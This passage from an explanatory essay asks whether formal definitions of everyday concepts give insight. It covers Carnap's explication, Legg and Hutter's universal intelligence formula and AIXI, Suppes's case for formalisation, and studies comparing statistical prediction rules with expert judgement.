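# Does defining everyday concepts such as intelligence in mathematics give insight or only restate them?

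## What it means to formalise an everyday concept

Formalising a concept or claim means stating it in mathematics or logic, so that people can derive what follows from it by fixed rules. Researchers have done this with probability, information, fairness, rationality and many other everyday concepts. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two researchers in artificial intelligence, did it with intelligence. They started from a sentence that many people would accept, roughly that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments. They turned it into an equation for "universal intelligence", which adds up an agent's expected reward across all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. The question is what someone who already accepted the sentence learns from the equation.

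### Carnap's explication

Much of the vocabulary for discussing how everyday concepts are formalised comes from Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher and logician of the Vienna Circle. *O explikaci* (Carnap, 1968), the Czech edition of a chapter he published in English in 1950, uses the word explication to mean replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that can serve the same purpose. The vague concept is called the explicandum and the exact one the explicatum. The explicatum needs explicit rules of use, such as a definition that ties it to other scientific concepts.

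Carnap thought formalising an everyday concept was an odd sort of problem, because it cannot be stated exactly before it is solved. The product of 3 and 5 is an exact question with a right answer, but saying exactly what is meant by "intelligence" would already be the solution. So it makes little sense to ask whether an explicatum (the exact concept that replaces the everyday one) is correct, though one can ask whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. De Benedetto (2023), in *Carnap’s Geometrical Methodology*, adds that the answer always depends on a purpose, and that several explicata of the same concept can be equally good.

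Carnap held that the starting concept should be clarified informally before anyone defines it. The person proposing the explication gives examples of the uses they have in mind, examples of uses they want to set aside, and perhaps a rough explanation. "I mean salt as cooks use the word, not in the chemist's wider sense" clarifies the concept that "sodium chloride" then explicates. Someone who wants to explicate "true" should likewise make clear that they mean the word as applied to statements, not to friends. The clarification is sufficient when a listener can predict how the speaker would apply the term in most simple, ordinary cases. Carnap complained that philosophers often skip this step and try to answer questions such as "What is life?" or "What is justice?" without first clarifying the terms.

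Clarifying what "intelligence" means involves deciding whether the word covers a chess program that can do nothing else, or a plant that grows towards the light, and whether the target is the trait by which IQ tests rank people or success at goals of any kind. Clarification can also produce insight by itself. De Benedetto recounts that Carnap, while clarifying "probability", found that the word covered two concepts, the support that evidence lends to a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event. He could distinguish them before he had a formula for either, so some of the insight that people credit to formal definitions may come from the informal clarification that precedes them.

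Carnap then set four criteria for the explicatum:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases in which they used the old one. He did not ask for a close match and allowed considerable differences.
- Exactness: the rules for using the new concept have an exact form and connect it with a system of scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept helps to formulate many general statements, which are empirical laws for a concept about the world and theorems for a logical one.
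- Simplicity: the definition, and the laws in which the concept occurs, are as simple as the other criteria allow. This matters mainly when two candidates are otherwise about equally good.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, all four criteria are matters of degree. Fruitfulness is the hardest to pin down. If it depends on the number of general statements, anyone can raise the count by producing trivial variants of one theorem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* notes that Carnap did not pursue this problem. How to weight the criteria is also an open question. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, takes up the philosopher Jonah Schupbach's distinction between two aims. Someone who wants better concepts for science will put fruitfulness first and accept whatever similarity remains, while someone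 who wants to understand the ordinary concept will do the reverse. Two readers with different aims can therefore disagree about a formula's merits even when they agree on the facts.

### Fish and temperature

Carnap's first example is the zoologists' replacement of the everyday concept of fish with a new one, which he called "piscis" to keep the two apart. "Fish" used to mean, roughly, an animal that lives in water, and in that sense whales and seals were fish. In Carnap's view, people who called a whale a fish were using their own word correctly. He thought the zoologists had changed the rules of the language, prompted by facts they had discovered, rather than refuted a belief.

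The zoologists could instead have defined a concept that kept the whales and seals and stayed closer to ordinary usage. They preferred piscis because cold-blooded vertebrates that breathe through gills share many properties, so a zoologist can make more general statements about them than about animals that merely live in water, which have rather little in common. Exactness alone would not have brought this gain, since the rejected concept could have been just as exact. The zoologists lost a scientific term for all the animals that live in water. Names such as starfish, cuttlefish and shellfish, which The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* lists, still carry the wide sense of "fish", and that sense remains more useful to somebody who wants to know what lives in the harbour.

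His other example, warmth, involves more mathematics. People first sort things into warm and cold, then compare them as warmer or cooler, and finally assign them numbers with a thermometer. The numbers are similar enough to the feeling, since in most cases where one thing feels warmer than another, its temperature is higher. But someone who enters a moderately heated room from an overheated one, and later from the cold, may judge it warmer the second time even though the thermometer gives the same reading. The thermometer also registers differences too small to feel. In both situations people now trust the thermometer over the feeling. They say "I thought the room was warmer, but I was wrong", which would have made little sense when "warmer" referred only to sensations on the skin.

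Carnap considered a concept of temperature closer to the everyday one, in which two things have the same temperature whenever nobody can feel a difference. He thought it possible but very inconvenient. It looks impossible, though, to assign numbers that match everything people feel. A can feel the same as B, and B the same as C, while A still feels warmer than C. If things must have the same number exactly when they feel the same, A and C need equal numbers because both feel the same as B, but different numbers because A feels warmer than C.

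Temperature as physicists define it appears in many laws. Pinder gives the example of the ideal gas law, which relates the temperature of a gas to its pressure and volume. De Benedetto mentions the objective scale and the richer measurements that came with it. The replacement leaves out the feeling of warmth or cold. If one person finds a bath warm and another finds it cool, a reading of 36 degrees does not settle whether either is mistaken.

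Carnap also warned that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity exactly, by prescribing the tests that measure it, then failed to find the laws they had hoped for and dropped the concept as unfruitful. He did not think this failure should end the search, since a comparative concept ("more than", without numbers) may still work where a numerical one does not. Anyone who proposes a number for intelligence runs the same risk, because the number may be well defined but unconnected to anything else.

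### Definitions, axioms and simplified models

People use "formalisation" for three different products, and each has its own way of going wrong.

A definition uses concepts that people already understand to fix when a term applies or what value it takes. Universal intelligence is one example. Another is the definition of "planet" that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2006: a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Under this definition, Pluto is no longer a planet. The definition contains hardly any mathematics, so an explication need not be a formalisation. A definition can fail by straying too far from the everyday concept it explicates, or by producing no further results.

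A set of axioms lists statements that a concept must satisfy and leaves the terms in them open. Carnap illustrates this with Giuseppe Peano's system for arithmetic, which has five axioms and three unexplained terms, "0", "number" and "successor". With some further rules for addition, the axioms yield 3 + 2 = 5. But infinitely many structures satisfy them, including the even numbers if "successor" means "add two". The axioms therefore do not determine what "5" means in "I have 5 fingers on my right hand". That requires an interpretation, which Gottlob Frege and later Bertrand Russell supplied by defining the numbers in logic. Carnap insisted on this because some writers believed that they had explicated probability when they had only written down axioms for it. The same could happen with intelligence. "An agent that earns at least as much reward as another in every environment is at least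 as intelligent" would be a reasonable axiom, but many incompatible measures satisfy it.

To build a simplified model, a researcher describes an invented situation with few parts and works out what happens in it. In the ideal gas model, molecules are points that do not attract each other, which is true of no real gas. This makes the gas's behaviour easy to derive, and the result is close to the truth for thin gases and poor for dense ones. The risk with a model is that its conclusion may depend on what its builder left out. If somebody proves a claim about intelligence for an agent in a small grid of squares, they need to check for this before applying the claim to anything larger.

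### Insight, restatement and four tests

A formal definition merely restates a concept when its users learn nothing from it that they did not already accept in words. It gives insight when it leads them to a consequence, distinction, correction or method that the informal concept had not supplied. Whether it does so depends on who the users are and what they had already worked out, since a theorem is in one sense already contained in its premises.

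If someone writes I for an agent's intelligence and G for its ability to achieve goals, then asserting that I = G only restates an informal definition in symbols. To compute G by adding up the agent's results over many environments, they must also decide how much each environment counts, which the equation leaves open. It is much harder to say whether their decision gives insight into intelligence or only into the formula. In *Two conceptions of criteria of adequacy for formalization*, Dutilh Novaes describes the underlying tension: a formalisation seems more fruitful the more it reveals that was not visible in the informal concept, but it is also supposed to be similar to that concept.

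Four tests help to judge particular cases. The first is whether the formal claim rules anything out. A definition alone excludes no event in the world, but claims that use it may. The ideal gas law implies that heating a gas in a sealed, rigid container raises its pressure, and an experimenter could find otherwise. If success is the only measure of ability, the claim "agents succeed to the extent of their ability" fits every possible outcome, even when it is written in symbols.

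Another test is whether the formal work exposes an unnoticed premise. Two plausible principles about evidence are that it confirms any hypothesis which implies it, and that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms what the hypothesis implies. Together they imply that any evidence E confirms any claim H, even an unrelated one. The joint claim "E and H" implies E, so E confirms the joint claim. The joint claim also implies H, so E confirms H. The philosopher Carl Hempel published a result of this kind in 1945, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Carnap with showing where it comes from. "Confirms" can mean that P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold, or that P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H without the evidence. A medical test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.1% to 2% confirms the diagnosis in the second sense,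 though the diagnosis remains very unlikely. Probabilities of 0 and 1 aside, the first principle holds for a rise in probability and the second for a threshold. The argument therefore depends on the unnoticed premise that "confirms" has the same meaning in both principles.

It also matters whether independent formalisations agree. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published definitions of what can be computed that looked nothing alike but turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Such agreement suggests that the result reflects the concept rather than one author's choices, unless the authors shared an unquestioned assumption. When formalisations disagree, a definition may be ad hoc, meaning that it fits some intuitions about the concept but a different formula could have been chosen just as well. A definition can still be useful in that case, as the zoologists' piscis was, even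 though an equally exact alternative would have included whales.

The last test is whether the formal version lets people correct or discover something. The thermometer passes easily, because someone who misjudged the room's temperature can use it to correct the mistake. Other cases are less clear, and the hard part is usually showing that people would not have found the same thing by arguing in words.

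There are three main views on what formal definitions of everyday concepts achieve. Defenders hold that formalisation gives insight because it exposes hidden assumptions and yields consequences that nobody had seen. Sceptics hold that it mostly restates what its users already believed, in symbols that make those beliefs look rigorous. A third group, following the Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson's objection to Carnap, holds that formalisation changes the subject, so what people learn from the exact concept doesn't answer their question about the everyday one.

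## Legg and Hutter's mathematical definition of intelligence

### One sentence from some 70 definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, brought together about 70 informal definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from researchers in artificial intelligence. One psychologist equated intelligence with the capacity to learn from experience, another with abstract thinking, and a third, Edwin Boring, with whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter noticed that certain features kept coming up. An individual interacts with an environment, it succeeds or fails at some goal there, and it can adapt when the goal or the environment changes. They put these together in one sentence:

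> Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

An agent is anything that acts, so the word covers people, animals and computer programs.

Legg and Hutter partly chose these features themselves. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), their fullest account of the formula, they derived their one-sentence definition from ten existing ones that they had picked because these took a similar view. They then argued that most of the others were compatible with it. They faulted the definition of intelligence as abstract thinking because abstract thinking would itself need a definition. Several researchers had required an intelligent system to use time or computing power efficiently, which Legg and Hutter considered either unnecessary or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argued, nobody would call it more intelligent than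 a human just because its brain is smaller. Such arguments are part of what Carnap called clarification. Legg and Hutter used them to establish, before giving any formula, that "intelligence" here means success at goals by any means, however wasteful.

Much of the mathematics came before the verbal definition, though, and the survey of definitions supplied reasons for calling the result intelligence. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) already described the ideal agent that he later called AIXI, along with ways of ranking other agents by intelligence. Legg and Hutter say that they obtained their measure from such a ranking. The verbal definition was in print a year before the collection. Legg and Hutter (2006) drew it from six definitions in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* and remarked in its favour that it can be formalised.

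### Agents, environments and rewards

To compare very different agents, Legg and Hutter put every problem an agent might face into a single format, which they took from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from rewards. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment, written μ, is a rule that does the same for each possible observation and reward.

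Legg and Hutter give the example of a guessing game. In each round the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the fallen coins are the observation. If the coins are fair, they show one head half the time, no heads a quarter of the time, and two heads a quarter of the time, so the best agent always guesses one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices this after some rounds and changes its guess.

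Legg and Hutter's definition refers to goals, so the agent needs a way to find out what its goal is. If the designer builds in a goal, the agent can pursue only that one. Explaining the goal requires language, which a dog or a simple program lacks. People train dogs with treats instead, and Legg and Hutter similarly used rewards. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns it. A game of chess becomes an environment that rewards winning. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, thought that practically any problem fits this format, including writing an award-winning novel, although somebody would still have to decide what makes a page of the novel worth rewarding.

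If we rank agents by their total reward, the ranking can depend on how many rounds we count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 rounds it trails by about 900 to 936. If the game never ends, both totals are infinite.

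Researchers usually deal with this by discounting, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. If its value falls by 5% per round, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 ten rounds ahead and 0.004 a hundred rounds ahead. But somebody has to choose the rate. At 5% the agent hardly plans beyond 20 rounds, and for any fixed rate there are tasks that require planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure, not a different one for each rate, so they admitted only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The agent's expected total reward in an environment, written V, then lies between 0 and 1, and each environment has its own balance of early and late rewards.

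Legg and Hutter conceded that having the environment give the rewards looks odd if the environment is the whole universe, which doesn't give rewards. A more accurate model, they wrote, would include a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. They made that system part of the environment to keep the model simple.

### Weighting infinitely many environments

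Legg and Hutter made the phrase "a wide range of environments" precise by taking it to mean all computable environments that respect the limit on rewards. An environment is computable if a program could calculate the probabilities of what the environment will do next. This includes games of chance, since a program that cannot predict a coin toss can still give each side a probability of one half. Legg and Hutter excluded uncomputable environments because nobody could run a test in them on a computer, and because most would have no structure for an agent to learn from. They added that physicists know of no uncomputable process.

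There are still infinitely many computable environments. If they all had the same weight, however small, the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter instead gave more weight to simpler environments, and justified this by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test is supposed to answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which would be marked wrong. Legg and Hutter concluded that preferring simple explanations is part of being intelligent, and that a measure of intelligence should reward it on average.

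Legg and Hutter illustrated the words "on average" with a game. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers "yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player answers "yes", but in that round the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might answer "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew. In their measure this game is only one of infinitely many environments. The same game without the shooting has a shorter description, so it gets more weight, and "yes" is the better answer there.

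Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty. A simple environment can be hard, and they describe a very complex one that is easy because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent could hardly predict what it will observe there, but it would succeed even if it did nothing. They use complexity because Occam's razor is about how complicated an explanation is, and the explanation here is a description of the whole environment.

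Legg and Hutter measured complexity using Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print "0" a trillion times. Most strings of zeros and ones can't be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that short. For an environment, K is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. These lengths depend on the reference machine, so the choice of machine can change how agents rank.

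Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity K has weight 2^(−K). Legg and Hutter also require a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. This guarantees that the weights add up to no more than 1.

### The formula and a toy case

The universal intelligence of an agent π, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is then

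Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E of computable environments with limited reward. In words, take the agent's expected total reward in each environment, multiply it by the environment's weight, and add up the results.

Suppose there were only two environments, A with complexity 1 and B with complexity 3. Their weights are 2^(−1) = 0.5 and 2^(−3) = 0.125. Agent P earns 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, while agent Q earns 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B.

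| Agent | A (weight 0.5) | B (weight 0.125) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.025 | 0.475 |
| Q | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.25 |

P scores nearly twice as much as Q only because of the weights, since their unweighted totals are both 1.1. If the two complexities were exchanged, making B the simpler environment, Q would score 0.4375 and P would score 0.2125.

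The real sum has infinitely many terms, and the weights fall so fast that a single environment of complexity 100 counts for almost nothing. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), nearly all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. The claim about the score is less certain. Because the weights have a finite total, the environments above some level of complexity must together hardly matter, but so many environments have tiny weights that this level could be higher than 100.

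Nobody can calculate the score exactly for an arbitrary agent, because no program can compute K in general. To show that a 50-bit program for an environment is the shortest, someone would have to rule out every program of 49 bits or fewer. They could run them all, but some would still be running after a year, and any of these could yet turn out to compute the environment. Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will eventually stop. People can find an upper limit on K, but they may have to lower it later if a shorter program finishes and turns out to work.

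### What the sentence did not contain

Legg and Hutter explain how their equation corresponds to the sentence. Comparing the two also shows what they had to decide when formalizing the sentence.

| Words of the sentence | Part of the formula | What Legg and Hutter decided |
|---|---|---|
| "Intelligence measures" | Υ(π) | Intelligence is a single number on one scale for all agents |
| "an agent's" | π | An agent is any rule for choosing actions, whatever its inner workings |
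| "ability to achieve" | V(π, μ) | Ability is expected total reward |
| "goals" | no symbol of its own; μ includes the rewards | Every goal takes the form of a reward signal |
| "in a wide range of environments" | the sum over all μ in E | The range is every computable environment with a total reward of at most 1 |
| (none) | 2^(−K(μ)) | Simpler environments count for more |

The most important additions include the reward signal and the computability requirement. The reward signal gives "goals" a definite meaning, but a narrower one than in ordinary use, since people can pursue a goal without anyone scoring them. The computability requirement sets the limits of "a wide range", which the informal definition left to the reader. Legg and Hutter treated these limits as provisional. They wrote that if physicists discovered a process that no program could compute, it might be possible to base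 a new version of the measure on a broader notion of computation.

The weights add the most to the informal definition, because no word in it corresponds to them. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that people do not usually mention Occam's razor when they define intelligence, but replied that using it well is an important part of intelligent behaviour. A reader could agree with that and still prefer other weights, such as ones based on how often living things meet each kind of environment. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the informal definition similar to many others but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the mathematical one. Someone could therefore accept the informal definition and reject the formula without contradiction, and in the toy case the choice of weights would decide which agent is more intelligent.

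### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Legg and Hutter's 2006 paper shows that the sum also equals the agent's expected reward in a single environment that mixes all the others in proportion to their weights. In effect, the agent's environment is drawn at random, with simpler environments more likely to be chosen, and the agent isn't told which one it got.

AIXI is the optimal agent for this lottery. It starts with every program that might be its environment and gives shorter programs more weight. After each observation and reward, it discards the programs that would have produced something else. It then considers every sequence of actions it could take and every response it might get, averages the rewards over the remaining programs by weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total. Such an agent that knew only the toy environments A and B would start by giving A four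 times the weight of B. Once it observed something that could not happen in A, it would act as if it were in B.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AIXI has the maximum score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which explains the theory behind AIXI, calls one agent at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward in the weighted mixture is at least as high. AIXI maximises this expected reward by construction, so its top score is not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence.

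The theorems about AIXI's performance are stronger evidence of insight. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) reports a proof that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. It also reports that a variant of AIXI eventually does as well as an agent that knew its environment from the start, wherever a general agent can. Hutter expected reasoning, creativity and most other traits of intelligence to emerge from AIXI's single equation, though he said most of these claims had yet to be investigated. Nobody can build AIXI itself, because it has to weigh infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Hutter called it a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm.

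### How the measure ranks other agents

Legg and Hutter could not compute scores, so they checked the measure by reasoning about a few simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, apart from agents that try to fail. It gets some reward in environments that give reward whatever the agent does, but it doesn't exploit even the simplest patterns.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, also has a very low score. It does extremely well in one environment, chess, but chess is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

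Legg and Hutter rank a crude but general learner, which they call "basic", above both the random agent and Deep Blue. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks at random. Almost every environment has some regularity that such an agent can use, so they expect it to beat the random agent almost everywhere, and to beat Deep Blue on trivial problems that Deep Blue cannot handle.

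Two small environments show this learner's limits. In the first, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The best strategy is to alternate between "up" and "down", but the basic agent ignores its previous action. An improved version, "2back", keeps records for the last two rounds and can learn to alternate.

The second environment is a playground slide. In round k, resting at the bottom earns 2^(−k−4), climbing earns nothing, and sliding down after climbing in the previous round earns 2^(−k). An agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total, while one that alternates between climbing and sliding earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Both table-keeping agents consider only the next reward, so they mostly rest. A third version, "2forward", estimates the next two rewards together and climbs.

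Legg and Hutter rank these three learners in ascending order and observe that this matches intuition. They mostly argue for this order rather than prove it. An agent with longer records, for example, has more cases to learn about, so it could learn more slowly than the basic agent in an environment where the extra records are useless. They admit that for more complex agents it is usually hard to establish which scores higher. They do not know where humans would rank. A person should do well in very simple environments, but the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they suggest that it may not score much higher than some learning programs.

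Legg and Hutter believed that their equation captured machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense", because they had started from a mainstream definition and formalised it piece by piece. Universal intelligence gives every agent an absolute value on a scale from the random agent to AIXI, whereas an IQ score ranks a person relative to other people. They called the measure objective and free of human bias, though they granted that the choice of reference machine leaves some bias in it. When critics said that everybody already knew all this, Legg and Hutter replied that nobody had combined the parts in this way before.

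Legg and Hutter did not regard the uncomputability of K as a flaw in a definition. Mathematicians define a random infinite sequence as one without any significant regularity, though no one can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If mathematicians instead defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter likewise wanted to define intelligence first and leave the search for tests that approximate the definition to later work. Legg and Veness agree that the measure as it stands is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

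Legg and Hutter still use the measure nineteen years after the full paper, but more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-authored, calls it the "Legg-Hutter score" and says that it does not use the score literally. The report discusses the path from AI at the level of a typical human to systems that outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything, and it uses the score to treat the two as points on one continuum without fixing a threshold for either. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, it suggests restricting the set to tasks of present or future human interest, but warns that a strict restriction of this kind would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

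## The case that formalisation gives insight

To write their formula, Legg and Hutter had to settle questions that their sentence had left open, such as how much each environment counts. Defenders of formalisation think that people learn from having to settle such questions, and from working with the exact concept afterwards. Their five main arguments come from different fields and concern different benefits.

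### Exact concepts in laws and theorems

Carnap argued that replacing a vague concept with a well-chosen exact one lets people establish laws and theorems that were out of reach before. If a law or theorem contains a vague concept, people may disagree about which cases it covers, and then they can neither test it properly nor prove it. An exact concept avoids this problem, and a well-chosen one, like the zoologists' piscis, also groups together things that have a lot in common.

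The beginnings of logic fit this argument well. Members of Plato's Academy practised debating by question and answer, using every kind of argument, including analogies and examples. Aristotle defined a narrower kind, the "syllogismos", in which a conclusion follows by necessity from what the speakers have already accepted. He later narrowed it again, to arguments with two premises and a conclusion, where each statement takes one of four forms: "All A are B", "No A are B", "Some A are B" or "Some A are not B". With so few forms, he could go through the pairs of premises and establish which yield a conclusion. "All A are B" and "All B are C" yield "All A are C". "Some A are B" and "Some B are C" yield no conclusion, since some birds are swimmers and some swimmers are fish, but no bird is a fish. A good debater could have judged any one of these arguments without the exact forms, but the complete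 survey required them. Restricting the forms also meant leaving out most of the arguments that people actually use.

The qualifier "well-chosen" matters because Carnap knew of exact concepts that had led to no laws. His argument therefore shows only that formalising a concept can give insight. Whether universal intelligence does so depends on the laws and theorems people find with it.

### Suppes on unstated assumptions

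Patrick Suppes, a Stanford philosopher who also worked on physics and experimental psychology, was more interested in what happens while people are formalising a theory. Scientists often argue about theories whose assumptions nobody has fully stated. As long as that is so, they cannot tell whether a conclusion really follows, or whether somebody has slipped in an extra assumption to get it. To formalise a theory, they have to write all the assumptions down. Suppes (1968), in *The Desirability of Formalization in Science*, concluded that formalisation clarifies concepts and helps to settle disputes about them. He gave six reasons for wanting it:

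- Explicitness: formalising related concepts brings out what they mean. Before Andrey Kolmogorov published his axioms for probability in 1933, people were confused even about what sort of thing has a probability.
- Standardisation: if all sciences used the same formal language, people could move between them more easily. Suppes granted that this was an empirical claim, though he expected the evidence to support it.
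- Generality: formalisation removes inessential features of the way people happen to think about a theory. Physicists had one version of quantum mechanics that used waves and another that used matrices, and a proof that the two have the same structure made the choice between them irrelevant.
- Objectivity: some psychologists explained learning by conditioning and others by the choice of strategies. For many of the standard experiments, Suppes reported, precise versions of the two theories also turn out to have the same structure.
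- Self-contained assumptions: if the authors of a theory state everything it needs at the start, nobody can rescue it later by adding an assumption whenever a result goes against it.
- Minimal assumptions: people can find out which assumptions a theory could do without. Suppes thought this a sensible question to ask about a branch of classical physics, but one that nobody could yet answer for psychoanalysis.

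Suppes applied this to special relativity. Its central equations, the Lorentz transformations, convert one observer's measurements of position and time into those of another moving at a constant velocity relative to the first. He complained that neither Hans Reichenbach nor Adolf Grünbaum, who had both written at length on the philosophy of space and time, gave a complete set of assumptions from which these equations follow. Some years earlier, he had shown that one assumption is enough. It uses "relativistic distance", a quantity that combines separation in space with separation in time. The assumption is that unaccelerated observers with identically calibrated instruments get the same value for this distance along the path of any unaccelerated object. This implies that the observers move at constant velocity relative to each other and that the equations are linear, so neither has to be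 assumed separately.

Another of his examples bears more directly on whether intelligence can be a number. Physicists distinguish quantities that add up, such as mass and length, from those that do not, such as temperature. Adding two litres of water at 20 degrees to another two litres at 20 degrees does not make four litres at 40. The physicist Norman Campbell claimed in 1920 that nobody could construct a temperature scale from direct comparisons alone, without relying on some earlier measurement, because temperatures cannot be physically added. Psychologists adopted this view.

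Suppes replied that a scale does not require addition, only a way to judge whether the difference between one pair of things equals the difference between another pair. For example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 30 to 40. In Fahrenheit these temperatures are 50, 68, 86 and 104, and the two steps are still equal, at 18 degrees each. Sums are not preserved, since 10 + 20 = 30 but 50 + 68 is not 86. Equal differences therefore do not depend on sums, and given suitable axioms they determine a scale up to the choice of unit and zero point. Arguing that intelligence cannot be a quantity because two minds do not add up to a cleverer one would repeat Campbell's mistake.

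Suppes thought that Campbell would not have made the claim if physicists had expected proofs of impossibility claims, as mathematicians do. He made the same complaint about linguists who said that conditioning could not, even in principle, explain how people learn a language. They had not said exactly what "in principle" meant, so it was unclear whether they were rejecting only the existing theory of conditioning or also any theory that added further concepts about behaviour.

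Suppes ended with a much stronger claim, that formalisation is the only general means of resolving conceptual conflict in science. His own examples do not support this. Four temperatures and some arithmetic are enough to show what was wrong with Campbell's reasoning, although proving that equal differences yield a scale takes axioms. Suppes also accepted that informal criticism is central to judging whether a formalisation is good. He noted that Kolmogorov's axioms still allow interpretations that match nobody's idea of probability, so they moved the discussion to a new level without ending it. In *Heuristics and the Axiomatic Method*, he later acknowledged that not everyone agrees that the axiomatic method is always appropriate or useful.

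### Fixed rules and misleading habits of thought

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes treats formal languages as tools for thinking, and she bases her argument on psychology. When people reason in the ordinary way, irrelevant things influence them. Applying a formal rule is mechanical and takes no ingenuity, so these influences have less chance to interfere. People who follow such rules can therefore reach correct conclusions that their usual habits of thought would have made them miss.

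Someone may call the argument "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" invalid because its conclusion is false. If they replace the words with letters ("All A are B; all C are A; so all C are B"), their knowledge of penguins can no longer distract them, and they can see that the conclusion follows from the premises, so a premise must be false.

Dutilh Novaes and another philosopher, Erich Reck, cite statistical prediction rules as evidence that fixed rules improve judgement. These are simple formulas that predict an outcome from a few pieces of information, using weights fitted to past cases. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared such rules with trained professionals. In a typical study, 14 counsellors predicted new students' end-of-year grades. They interviewed each student for 45 minutes and could also consult school grades, several aptitude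 tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

In psychiatry, the Goldberg rule uses a patient's results on a standard personality questionnaire to predict whether the patient will be diagnosed with neurosis or psychosis. It is right 70% of the time, while experts range from 55% to 67%. One reason for the gap may be that a doctor who has just diagnosed a disease is more likely to diagnose it again in another patient on the same day. Another may be that experts are inconsistent, whereas a formula always gives the same answer to the same input. Radiologists who look at the same chest X-ray on different days contradict their earlier verdict in 20% of cases.

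Dutilh Novaes and Reck say that rules won about 60% of comparisons overall and tied the other 40%. That is too favourable to the rules. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined the studies on human health and behaviour and found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Counting every narrow win might raise the rules' share to 60%, but the remaining studies could not all be ties because clinicians won some of them.

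Other summaries also favour rules over human judgement, but they differ on by how much. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* concluded from 136 studies that rules are almost always at least as good as human judgement. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the clinician did better in no more than 5% of these studies, a little under the lowest figure from Grove and colleagues. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) drew on 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for the statistical methods.

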